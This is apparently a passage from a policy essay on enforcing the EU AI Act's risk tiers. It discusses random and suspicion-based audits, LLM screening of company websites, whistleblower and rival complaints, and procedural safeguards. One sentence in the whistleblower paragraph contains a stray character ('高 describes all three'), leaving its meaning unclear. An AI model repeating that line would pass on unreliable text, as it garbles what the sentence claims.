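Random checks would let a small staff oversee more systems. Article 80 allows authorities to make appropriate checks using the register of exempted systems, and an initial check could give them the "sufficient reason" they need for a full evaluation. If the register held 2,000 systems and authorities checked 100 at random each year, each system would have a 5% chance of being checked in any one year and about a 19% chance over four years. At the four-year odds, a developer that saves €1 million by under-classifying would be deterred only if it expected to lose at least about €5.4 million when checked. A large company could face a loss that size, but most start-ups could not, because the limits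 on their fines are lower.

Authorities could improve their chances of finding misclassified systems by choosing part of the sample at random and the rest on suspicion. Without the random part, developers would learn which descriptions attract attention and avoid them. Authorities could also use the random part to measure how often developers misclassify their systems, which nobody knows yet.

Authorities would have to search the market for products outside the register, and software could do much of the searching. When the language models in the appliedAI Institute's study of start-up websites made mistakes, they nearly always chose too high a tier. For screening, that is the better kind of error, because an official can discard a false alarm but can't investigate a company the tool never flags. An authority should still test such a tool on new cases before relying on it.

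Whistleblowers can supply evidence of why a company chose its tier, which searches can't. An engineer may know that managers rewrote a description after a lawyer called the product high-risk. The AI Office now has a confidential reporting tool for people who work with model developers, a complaint form for the public, and a channel for companies that build on other firms' models. 高 describes all three. Business customers may be the best informants because they see the technical documents and don't work for the developer, although some will depend on it too heavily to complain.

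Rival companies are another likely source of complaints. A firm that has paid for high-risk compliance has a strong incentive to report a competitor that hasn't. Some complaints will be exaggerated, but a rival can point the authority to a specific feature, which the authority can then check for itself.

More aggressive enforcement would also increase the risk of arbitrary decisions. Officials who fear blame may call a harmless product high-risk, and authorities in different countries may reach different conclusions about the same product. The AI Act provides some protection. Authorities must share the results of cross-border cases, other countries can object to a ban, and the AI Office must give a company its preliminary findings before ruling against it. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the AI Office's fines.

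These safeguards take time, and a developer with a dangerous product could use them all to delay. An authority can reduce that problem by taking urgent measures before it decides the tier, such as suspending a harmful feature immediately. In ordinary cases, publishing the reasons for a decision is probably more useful than deciding quickly. If an authority explains why it moved one hiring tool up a tier, developers of similar tools can correct their own classifications before anyone has to investigate them.
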